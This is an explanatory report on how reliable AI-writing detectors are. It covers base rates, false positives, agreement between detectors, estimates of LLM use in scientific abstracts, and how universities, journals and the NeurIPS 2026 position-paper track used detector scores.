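Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same results in one step. A flag multiplies the odds that an LLM wrote the essay by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. With a detection rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%, the multiplier is 17, so the odds become 17 to 9, a probability of about 65%.

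A teacher rarely knows any of the three inputs exactly. Nobody can observe the base rate in a particular class. Pangram's reported false positive rate is 0.02%, but the true rate could be as high as 0.11%. At a base rate of 1% and a detection rate of 85%, that would mean 11 false flags for every 85 correct ones. The detection rate could also fall if students move to a new LLM. If the detector catches 20% of AI-written essays instead of 85%, then at a 10% base rate and a 1% false positive rate, only 20 of every 29 flags are right.

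The calculation also assumes that every essay is either unaided or ghostwritten. Suppose another 200 of the 1,000 students had an LLM polish their own drafts, and the detector flags 64% of those essays, as Pangram did with polished abstracts. Even if it never flagged an unaided essay, only 85 of its 213 flags (40%) would be for ghostwritten essays.

### Checking every essay a student writes

The risk of a false flag grows with the number of essays checked. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is 1%, an honest student who submits 40 essays over a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). At a rate of 0.02%, the chance is 0.8%.

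False positives may instead be concentrated among a few writers. If 2% of students write in a style that the detector flags half the time, and it never flags anyone else, the average false positive rate is again 1%. But each of those students would receive about 20 flags over 40 essays, and a disciplinary panel that treated the flags as independent evidence would be almost certain that an innocent student had cheated.

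The evidence on how much errors cluster is limited. Pangram's "AI" and "Mixed" verdicts on the 2022 applications were spread across nearly as many applicants as random errors would have been, so they were not heavily concentrated on a few people. But *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that a free Pangram model's false positives on web pages were concentrated on particular sites, probably because something in a site's template triggered the detector.

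### When two detectors agree

Agreement between two detectors is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. If 1,000 of 10,000 essays are machine-written, and each detector catches 85% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the human essays, a flag from one detector is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both flag about 722 machine essays and one human essay, so a double flag is right 99.9% of the time. If half of the human essays that one detector wrongly flags are also flagged by the other, 45 human essays get a double flag, and a double flag is right 94% of the time.

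The seven detectors that Liang and colleagues ran on 91 TOEFL essays in 2023 often made the same mistakes. On average, they wrongly flagged 61.2% of the essays. If their errors had been unrelated, all seven would have flagged at most about three of the same essays (0.612⁷ × 91), but they all flagged 18, probably because most of them relied on GPT-2. A teacher who tried all seven could have mistaken this agreement for overwhelming confirmation.

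Flags from two detectors that work differently can be stronger evidence than a flag from one. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* compared the free Pangram model, a trained classifier, with Binoculars on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. The two detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. This is good evidence that their errors on web pages are unrelated. The result may not carry over to essays, which have no site templates and where both detectors could react to the same formal phrasing.

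Clean verdicts from two detectors are also weaker evidence of human writing than they look, because detectors tend to miss the same machine-generated texts. On the RAID benchmark, the commercial Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that the free Pangram model missed, but only 4% of those the free model caught. The free model and Binoculars also tended to miss the same texts, though less strongly.

### Can a human reader confirm a flag?

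Human readers are often unreliable. The reviewers in the study by Gao and colleagues missed about a third of ChatGPT's abstracts, and Isley and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.70 for admissions officers, using GPTZero's verdicts as the standard.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that experience makes a large difference in spotting machine-generated text. They hired freelancers, all native English speakers, to judge whether articles were written by a human or a machine. The human articles were under 1,000 words and came from American newspapers and magazines. An LLM wrote a counterpart to each from its title, subtitle, length and place of publication. Each of the five rounds had 30 human and 30 machine articles, and the rounds grew harder. The machine articles came first from GPT-4o, then from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased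 GPT-4o, o1-pro, and o1-pro told to sound human.

In the GPT-4o round, four readers who did not use LLMs for writing caught 56.7% of the machine articles but wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. This is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who often wrote or edited with LLMs caught 92.7% in the same round and wrongly flagged 3% to 4%. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five made one error, missing an article by o1-pro. GPTZero caught 128 of the 150 machine articles, and the best version of Pangram caught 149 but flagged four human ones.

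The vote hides large differences between the five. One of them caught only five of the 30 plain o1-pro articles and none of the humanized ones. Another wrongly flagged nine of the 30 human articles in the Claude round. A department that relies on one experienced colleague could get results as poor as either of these.

If a detector's flag is right 65% of the time and an inexperienced reader agrees with it, Bayes' rule raises the odds by a factor of 56.7/51.7, or 1.1, and the probability to 67%. The experienced readers, averaged over all five rounds, caught 87% of machine articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of human ones. Agreement from one of them would raise the probability from 65% to 97% if the reader and the detector make unrelated mistakes. That is doubtful, because the experienced readers looked for overused words such as "crucial" and for formulaic sentences and endings, and a trained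 classifier may well rely on the same features. Russell and colleagues also make no claim about scientific papers, where formulaic sentences are normal.

Markers who have no reason to be suspicious hardly ever notice AI-written work. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted entirely AI-written work to unsupervised assessments in five modules of a British psychology degree, covering every year of study. The study was blind, and 94% of the submissions went undetected. On average, their grades were half a grade boundary higher than those of real students. A marker's failure to notice anything is therefore almost no evidence that a student wrote the work.

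Early-career academics do not do much better on abstracts in their own subject. In *Human versus artificial intelligence*, AL-Rawas, Abdul Qader and colleagues (2026) gave 150 dental abstracts, half of them written by ChatGPT, to six academics from six universities, all with at most two years' experience. The academics had difficulty telling them apart, whether or not they worked at a research university. GPTZero classified 135 of the 150 abstracts (90%) correctly, but that figure does not separate false flags from misses, so it does not show how far to trust a single flag.

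### From flags to the share of a literature

A journal that wants to know how many of its authors use LLMs does not have to be right about any one of them. If the true share of machine-written texts is s, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f, a detector flags d × s of all texts correctly and f × (1 − s) wrongly. Solving for s gives

s = (flag rate − f) / (d − f)

The detector that flagged 130 of 1,000 essays had a detection rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%. The formula gives (13% − 5%) / (85% − 5%) = 10%, which is the correct share of machine-generated essays, even though 45 of the 130 flagged essays were written by people.

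The estimate is only as accurate as the detection and false positive rates used to calculate it. If the detector actually catches 50% of the machine essays, the same 130 flags give an estimate of 8% / 45%, or about 18%. Estimates for abstracts have the same problem. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the 2023 to 2025 abstracts that Karr and colleagues collected and none from a decade earlier. If researchers had an LLM write the abstracts from their articles, the corrected share is 14.9 / 97.4 = 15%. If they had it polish their own text, the share is 14.9 / 64.4 = 23%, and lighter edits than those in that experiment would push it higher.

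An estimate of the share of AI text also depends on measuring the detector's false-positive and detection rates on the right texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used the free Pangram model, with its threshold set to flag 1% of human benchmark texts. On web pages from before 2022, the model flagged 4.5% of the purely English ones and 28.5% of the bilingual ones, so the study based its correction on those pages. It also left out test texts from a corpus that the model had trained on. Including them would have raised the measured detection rate from 73% to 90% and lowered the estimated share of AI text by about a fifth. The study's corrected estimate is that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

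### Estimates from word counts

Several teams count words instead of using a detector. An early example, *ChatGPT "contamination"* (Gray, 2024), estimated that 60,000 to 85,000 more papers than expected used LLM-favoured terms in 2023, or 1.15% to 1.63% of all articles in a large database.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed the idea of excess deaths from research on the COVID-19 pandemic. They took 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict what share of abstracts would contain it in 2024. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than predicted, so presumably the writers of at least 5.2% of that year's abstracts used an LLM. Earlier surges in vocabulary came from subjects such as Ebola or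 the pandemic, but nearly all the excess words in 2024 were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives.

Combining marker words raises the minimum estimate of LLM use, because an abstract without "potential" may contain another marker. Kobak and colleagues tested two non-overlapping sets of words. The share of abstracts with at least one of 291 rarer words was 13.6 percentage points above the prediction. For a set of ten common words, such as "crucial" and "insights", the difference was 13.4 points. The average, 13.5%, is a lower bound, since an LLM can edit an abstract without adding any marker, and it amounts to at least 200,000 papers a year.

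Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, turned the lower bound into an estimate. Their formula has the same form as the correction for detectors, but uses a word instead of a detector. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", which is the word's flag rate. The earlier trend predicted 33%, which is its false positive rate. Its detection rate, the share of LLM-edited abstracts that contain it, is unknown but cannot exceed 100%, so the true share of LLM-edited abstracts is at least (50 − 33) / (100 − 33) = 25%. With a large set of markers, nearly every LLM-edited abstract contains at least one, so the detection rate is close to 100% and the minimum is close to the true share.

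This method estimates LLM use at 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 53% in 2025, and at 52% and 77% of whole papers in the same years. In a simulation with known answers, it was never off by more than two percentage points. The simulation did not test the main assumption, that human vocabulary would have followed its old trend. An error in that assumption matters most where the marker words were already common. The share of American papers with at least one marker rose from 93% in 2022 to 97% in 2025, and Holzwarth and colleagues estimate LLM use at 39%, which implies that about 95% of the papers would have contained a marker anyway. If the true figure were 96%, the estimate would fall to 25%. The estimate for all countries is less sensitive to the assumption, because the share rose further, from 83% to 95%. It is also consistent with a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, cited by Holzwarth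 and colleagues, in which over 70% of respondents said they used LLMs for writing assistance.

In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025), Liang, Zhang and colleagues measured overall word frequencies in human papers from 2020 and in LLM-generated text, then found the blend of the two that best matched each month's papers. Across 1.1 million papers, the estimated share of LLM-modified sentences reached 22.5% in computer science abstracts by September 2024, compared with 7.7% in mathematics and 8.9% in Nature portfolio journals. On test mixtures with known shares, the error was below 3.5 percentage points. The method also found 2.4% to 3.4% in November 2022, when the true share was presumably near zero, so small estimates should be reduced by about that much.

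Estimates of LLM use across many abstracts are weakest when they rely on LLM text for comparison, because nobody knows which prompts scientists use. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two studies of this kind estimated 35% and 18% for the same computer science abstracts of early 2024. A sentence-level estimate also doesn't show how many abstracts are affected. If 22.5% of sentences are LLM-modified, an LLM could have rewritten 22.5% of the abstracts completely or half the sentences in 45% of them.

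### Why the estimates differ so much

Detectors run over whole literatures usually give lower estimates of AI use than the newest word counts. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (Cong and Zhu, 2024) trained 48 classifiers on abstracts revised by GPT-3.5 and estimated that by the end of 2023 authors had used GPT to revise 22% of computer science abstracts and 3.5% of mathematics abstracts. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (She, preprint, January 2026) ran Pangram on articles from 13 biomedical journals, excluding their methods sections. Pangram flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021, almost none from 2022 to 2024, and a passage in 12.4% of those from 2025.

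| Study | Texts | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | Articles of 2023, all fields | Papers above the expected number with LLM-favoured terms | 1.15–1.63% |
| Cong and Zhu | arXiv abstracts, end of 2023 | Abstracts that GPT revised, by trained classifiers | 3.5% (mathematics) to 22% (computer science) |
| Liang and colleagues | Abstracts, September 2024 | LLM-modified sentences | 7.7% (mathematics) to 22.5% (computer science) |
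| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Abstracts an LLM worked on, lower bound | 13.5% |
| She | 13 biomedical journals, 2025 | Papers with a passage Pangram flags | 12.4% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers, 2025 | Papers with any sign of LLM editing | 77% |

The last two rows cover the same field and year. In She's tests, Pangram detected nearly all sections written entirely by an LLM. Three leading LLMs each rewrote the abstract, introduction or discussion of ten old papers, and Pangram flagged every result. It missed some text from ChatGPT 5.1, which was then a few weeks old. So 12.4% is probably close to the share of papers in those journals with a largely machine-written passage. If 77% of papers had some LLM help, Pangram would have flagged only about one in six of them (12.4 / 77), which is plausible if most authors use an LLM for a sentence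 here and there. The two rows also cover different journals. She's list includes *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, where Kobak and colleagues found a lower bound of 7%.

She attributes the near absence of flags before 2025 to publication delays of a year or more. Delays cannot fully explain it, since Kobak and colleagues found excess vocabulary in at least 10% of 2024 abstracts from Nature-family journals. Pangram probably missed much of the lighter AI editing.

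Studies that compare countries rank them similarly. In 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 85% for South Korea, 82% for China and 28% for the United Kingdom. She reports flagged passages in 32% of South Korean papers, 26% of Chinese ones and 7.4% of American ones. These gaps may overstate the difference in use. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may use LLMs as often but be better at noticing and deleting telltale words.

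Flags can also reveal patterns within a literature. One check started with six papers that looked entirely AI-generated and tested 18 others that the same senior authors published in 2025. Only two of the 18 came out as fully human. Random errors are very unlikely to produce such a cluster, but the detector may be misreading these researchers' style. Running it on papers they published before ChatGPT would show whether it does.

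An editor could use a literature-wide estimate of LLM use as the base rate when judging a single flag. Suppose an LLM had worked on 680 of 1,000 abstracts, as the estimate for December 2025 implies, and a detector caught 85% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. It would flag 594 abstracts, and an LLM would have worked on 578 of those (97%). It would clear the other 406, including 102 that an LLM had worked on. Real detectors catch a smaller share of lightly edited abstracts, so they would wrongly clear more.

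## How have universities, journals and conferences used detectors, and with what results?

Several universities have dropped Turnitin's detector because of false positives, student complaints or the company's licence terms. Some journals and conferences have begun to screen submissions with Pangram, and in 2026 one conference rejected papers because of their Pangram scores.

### Washington State University's memo

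Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detection in February 2026 but kept the company's plagiarism checker. Vice provost Bill Davis explained why in a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (2026).

Davis's main concern was false positives. Davis calculated that, at a false positive rate of 1%, Turnitin had probably wrongly flagged about 1,485 of the 148,547 assessments it checked in the autumn term of 2024. According to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), Vanderbilt University made the same calculation when it switched the detector off in August 2023, and estimated 750 false flags among 75,000 papers.

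Davis estimated the 1,485 false flags by applying a 1% false-flag rate to every assessment, including any that an LLM wrote. That rate is the lower end of a 1–2% range that the memo attributes to Turnitin, while the company's own target is below 1%. If an LLM had written a fifth of the assessments, a 1% rate would give 1,188 false flags among the remaining 118,838, and a 0.1% rate would give 119. The memo does not include the total number of flags, so readers cannot calculate from it what share were wrong.

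The figures from disciplinary hearings are better evidence because they come from real cases. Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the hearing boards' cases about AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted only a detector's result. Some of these students may still have used AI, since a board has to clear guilty students too when it lacks enough evidence. Davis also wrote that students were increasingly distressed and angry about accusations, and that they could not raise problems early because only instructors see Turnitin's result.

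The university had already barred instructors from using a detector as the only evidence in a case, and Davis kept that rule. Davis also warned against relying on an instructor's suspicion alone, citing the experiment by Russell and colleagues in which even experienced readers wrongly flagged some human articles. The memo recommends redesigning assessments so that students do part of the work under secure conditions.

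In a forum post, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, faculty members objected that their university had cancelled Turnitin's AI detection mid-semester without warning them. Some had used a flag only as a reason to look further, for instance by comparing an essay with the student's earlier writing. They asked how the university had measured students' distress, and who would help the online and writing-heavy courses that cannot easily switch to in-person exams. They also said the university was buying AI products and encouraging their use while offering little help to staff who had to identify misuse.

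Their strongest objection was that the memo relied largely on cases based only on a detector result, a practice the university had already banned. If instructors had followed the rule, those cases would never have reached a hearing. But a third of the cases reached one on a detector result alone, so the rule was not enough to prevent misuse. The official reply conceded that staff should have had more notice and said the subscription's renewal date had determined the timing. It accepted that faculty generally look at other evidence too, but said the false positives and resulting complaints still made the software a problem.

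### Newby v. Adelphi University

In January 2026, a New York court considered an accusation of AI use based on a detector score. In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University, had submitted a history essay written with help from a tutor in a university support programme. His professor gave it a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

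The university's academic integrity officer recorded a violation and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then told Newby by email that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and encouraged him to contest the result. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later.

Justice Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the violation and ordered Adelphi to expunge it from Newby's record. New York courts leave private universities wide discretion over discipline and ask only whether a university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules. Marber found against Adelphi on four points:

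- The professor's email undermined the accusation, which left the decision without a valid basis.
- Adelphi did not give Newby the chance to consult an adviser of his choice, as its code of conduct promises.
- The officer did not consider the results from the two other detectors.
- The officer who had made the decision also heard the appeal, so the appeal was not meaningful.

Marber did not decide whether an LLM wrote the essay or whether Turnitin's detector is reliable. The evidence that Adelphi ignored also came from detectors, and a detector's failure to flag a text is often weak evidence that a human wrote it. The ruling requires a university to weigh the student's evidence but does not forbid it to use a detector.

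*AI And Plagiarism In Higher Education* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, compares the case with *Yang v. Neprash*. The University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student over alleged AI use in an exam, and a federal court dismissed his complaint in October 2025. The professor had not relied on a detector, but the answers were unlike the student's earlier writing and contained ideas that the classes had not covered. The student had detailed notice of the allegations, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and a right of appeal. The two universities differed in both evidence and procedure, so the comparison cannot show that avoiding detectors protects a university in court. Steptoe advises universities to treat a detector's flag as a reason to investigate and to let students challenge the tool's reliability.

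### Which universities have switched detection off?

Davis names six other American research universities that have banned Turnitin's detector in misconduct cases: Berkeley, Colorado State, Indiana, Michigan State, Oregon State and the University of Washington. According to statements quoted by Token Runner, Yale's teaching centre does not endorse detection software, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison decided against a campus-wide tool. Davison (2026), in *Why universities are turning off the 'AI polygraph'*, reports that major South African universities are also switching detectors off. The University of Kentucky warns staff on its *AI Detectors* page that a tool's accuracy can change within a semester as companies release and update LLMs.

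Recent departures from Turnitin in Britain have more to do with data. The company planned new licence terms that would let it use students' submissions to develop AI tools. After universities protested, it postponed the change until at least 1 September 2027 (Carrillo, 2026, *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash*). The University of Southampton decided not to renew its contract because Turnitin still intends to revisit the change. Newcastle University is leaving for a similar reason, and University College London is phasing out Turnitin's submission and marking tool (Times Higher Education, 2026, *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns*). A Turnitin spokesperson replied that the company does not train a generative model, only the classifier that identifies AI text.

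The University of Westminster also cited its view that AI detectors are "probabilistic rather than conclusive" and risk false positives (Luckhurst, 2026, *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount*). It added that Turnitin's plagiarism checker does little against AI-written work and that having several submission systems confused students.

After a pilot and 13 workshops in spring 2026, Arcadia University in Pennsylvania announced that it would renew Turnitin's AI detector for the next academic year. It told instructors to treat the detector's percentage as a reason for further review, to consider the student's previous work and the assignment, and to use the report to start a conversation. The university's lawyers then advised against renewal because the new terms gave Turnitin a permanent licence to use student papers, according to Arcadia's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection*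 (2026). The service stopped in June. The university had been satisfied with the detector, so its decision is not evidence that the detector performed badly.

American schools still use detectors widely. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* cites a national poll in which more than 40% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used one in the previous school year. Broward County in Florida, one of the largest school districts in the country, is paying more than $550,000 for three years of Turnitin. Its director of innovative learning told NPR that the tool saves teachers time and supports conversations with students, but does not decide grades.

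### NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, has a track for position papers, which argue for a view. In 2026 the track's chairs allowed authors to use LLMs only for copy-editing and similarly minor edits, and asked them to state how they had used AI. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, the chairs describe how they enforced these rules.

The chairs screened the submissions with Pangram 3.3.2, which divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window that has more than a 75% probability of containing AI text. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. As a control, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on similar subjects, held before ChatGPT's release, and none scored 50% or more. Because the control sample was small, the true false-positive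 rate could still be as high as about 2%, but that would account for fewer than 20 of the high scores at NeurIPS.

The large windows can exaggerate how much of a paper an LLM wrote. If a 3,000-word paper has a 100-word machine-written paragraph in every 300 words, the default setting could flag all ten windows, for a score of 100%, while windows of 100 words might flag 10 out of 30, for a score of 33%. The chairs therefore switched to windows of about 100 words, and the share of submissions scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The smaller windows also miss more machine-written text. Of ten papers that ChatGPT had written entirely, only seven still scored at least 90%.

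The chairs combined the new scores with other information about the authors.

| Score | Further condition | Submissions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected without appeal |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected submission, or had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them scoring this high | 79 | Rejected without appeal |
| 50% or more | The author declared no AI use or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected without appeal |
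| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the author supplied evidence by 15 June |

The chairs rejected 178 submissions (18.4% of the total) without review under the first three rules. About 123 submissions (12.7%) scored at least 90%, so the chairs presumably counted some of them under the second or third rule.

Authors in the last group could appeal with an online copy of the paper with a version history. They had to identify a version from before they used AI, one from just after the heaviest AI editing, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. The chairs published their account before the deadline, so it does not include the outcome of the appeals.

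Almost all the rejected papers probably contained a good deal of LLM wording, but it is harder to tell whether their authors had broken the rule, because it allowed copy-editing. The chairs tested whether Pangram could distinguish permitted from forbidden edits on ten 100-word passages from the 2022 papers, which GPT-5.5 edited or rewrote in different ways. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden edits and none of those the chairs considered permissible, even when they changed the wording heavily. It also never flagged a passage in which the LLM had written 20% or less.

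Ten passages are too few to settle the question, because the true rate could be about 26% and still produce no flags in ten. Karr and colleagues found that an earlier version of Pangram flagged 64% of human-written abstracts polished by a different LLM. An author who wrote a whole paper and then had an LLM polish every paragraph might therefore have scored above 80%.

The third rule is hardest on honest authors whose style resembles an LLM's. Those who truthfully declared that they had used no AI faced a threshold of 50%, while those who admitted some use faced one of at least 80%. The chairs' reasoning is understandable, because a high score contradicts a declaration of no AI use. The low false positive rate on old papers suggests that the rule caught few honest authors, but any it did catch could not appeal.

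Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* describes the dispute over this decision that followed a rejected author's complaint on Reddit. Critics objected to circular reasoning, possible false positives and the use of a closed commercial product. *An Analysis of AI-Generated Content* applied the same detector and thresholds to a workshop's papers and found that solo-authored papers tended to score higher than average. This partly supports the chairs' extra scrutiny of authors with several solo papers.

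### PNAS Nexus and the American Association for Cancer Research

The journal PNAS Nexus lists Pangram among its editorial assessment tools, according to Nakajima and Mizuno's *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, which tested the detector. Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks, reports in its guide *PNAS AI Policy* that the sister journal PNAS does the same. PNAS Nexus does not ban AI writing, but authors must disclose any use of AI to draft or edit text and name the tool and version, according to Manusights' *PNAS Nexus AI Policy*. If Pangram flagged a paper there, an editor could therefore check the methods section to see whether the author had disclosed using AI.

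The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) used a detector to study its submissions rather than to reject them. Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* analysed 46,500 abstracts, 46,021 methods sections and 29,544 reviewer comments from ten AACR journals, covering 2021 to 2024. The detector was Pangram, according to Requarth's *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*.

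| Text | Flagged before ChatGPT (2021 to September 2022) | Flagged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 40 of 18,467 (0.22%) | 2,749 of 11,959 (23%) |
| Methods sections | 13 of 18,303 (0.07%) | 1,209 of 11,875 (10%) |
| Reviewer comments | 4 of 12,908 (0.03%) | 348 of 7,211 (4.8%) |

If the detector still wrongly flagged 0.22% of human abstracts in 2024, at most about 26 of the 2,749 flags that year were false. But the detector could not distinguish abstracts written by an LLM from those an LLM had only translated or edited. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have used an LLM, so a journal that rejected every flagged abstract would mostly reject work from researchers in other countries.

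Flagged manuscripts were also considerably more likely to be rejected before peer review, wherever the authors worked. Weaker papers may be more likely to contain AI text, so this does not show that editors penalised the writing.

The study also suggests that a ban has little effect without enforcement. In late 2023 the journals prohibited reviewers from using generative AI. Detections in reviewer comments fell that quarter and then started rising again. Evanko and Di Natale describe the fall as more than 50%, but the counts they give fell from 46 to 34, or 26%.

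The AACR's rules for conference abstracts also rely on disclosure. Authors may use AI to produce new text if they say so in a sentence at the end of the abstract, and they remain responsible for its accuracy (AACR, 2025).

### The case for screening and the case against it

The NeurIPS chairs argue that AI-generated text is often polished but can depart from what the authors meant, and that submitting it leaves reviewers to do the checking and makes it unclear who deserves credit for the ideas. They had asked authors to declare their use of AI, but concluded from the number of high scores that declarations were not enough. An unenforced rule disadvantages authors who follow it, because they spend weeks writing while others can submit several generated papers.

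Supporters also point to the accuracy of the best tools, such as Pangram, which wrongly flagged one of 5,000 old PNAS abstracts. Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions set a limit on false positives, which they call a "policy cap", before choosing a detector, as they did in their own test. They also recommend regular audits, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

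Opponents mostly worry about the effects on people who are wrongly flagged. Davis and the Washington State hearing boards saw accusations damage students' trust and wellbeing. Ailsa Ostovitz, a pupil in Maryland, told NPR that a teacher lowered her grade after a detector gave a 31% probability of AI use. The teacher later accepted that the work was hers. Ostovitz now runs every assignment through several detectors and rewrites the sentences they flag, which adds about half an hour each time. Mike Perkins, an academic integrity researcher, told NPR that the tools are "not fit for purpose". Carrie Cofer, a teacher in Cleveland, thinks pupils will find a way around detectors and would rather schools did not spend money on them.

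Requarth calls Pangram's studies of newspapers and peer review credible but criticises the company for publishing individual authors' names next to the label "AI-generated".

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between tools. Washington State's objections concern Turnitin, which does not publish its measured false positive rate, while NeurIPS relied on a product with very few recorded errors on old papers. A low false positive rate means that a detector rarely flags unaided writing, but someone may still lose a paper or a grade over editing help that the rules allow.

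Detectors also raise confidentiality concerns. Davis warned instructors that uploading student work to an outside detector could violate privacy law and students' intellectual property rights. NeurIPS got Pangram to agree not to keep any of the submitted papers.

### What counted as evidence beyond the score?

Institutions differ most in what they require before acting on a detector score. The table compares their rules and, for the two court cases, what the university relied on.

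| Institution | What the score or suspicion led to | Evidence beyond the score |
|---|---|---|
| Washington State University | A possible misconduct hearing | Some other evidence, though instructors did not always supply it |
| Adelphi University, 2024 | A recorded violation and a workshop | The professor's report, which said the student admitted using Grammarly |
| University of Minnesota | Expulsion | No detector; earlier writing, unfamiliar ideas and a hearing |
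| Arcadia University, 2026 pilot | Further review by the instructor | Previous work, the assignment and a conversation |
| NeurIPS, score of 90% or more | Rejection without review | None |
| NeurIPS, score of 80% to 90% | A request for proof | A version history from the author |
| ICLR 2026 | Review by senior organisers | Signs of extensive or careless undisclosed use, such as invented references |

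ICLR, another AI conference, uses a detector to choose which papers to examine more closely, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*. False claims and invented references break its rules whether or not an LLM produced them, so its organisers can act on a verified error without proving who wrote the text.

John Grady, a teacher at Shaker Heights High School in Ohio, uses a similar approach with essays. He told NPR that he runs every essay through GPTZero and, if the score is above 50%, checks the document's revision history for how long the pupil worked and how many edits they made. If both are low, he asks the pupil about it. He estimates that about 75% of those who used AI admit it, and he lets them rewrite the essay for less credit.

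Adelphi's code of conduct required the university to show that a violation was more likely than not. The NeurIPS chairs placed the burden of proof on authors, arguing that the research community should not be responsible for drawing finer distinctions among people who use AI heavily. This policy is easier to justify for a conference paper, which can be submitted elsewhere, than for a violation on a student's record. It also assumes that authors have kept drafts. Someone who wrote unaided in a program without a version history might have little to show, although the chairs were willing to consider other evidence. They expect drafts and version histories to become a standard requirement in future years.
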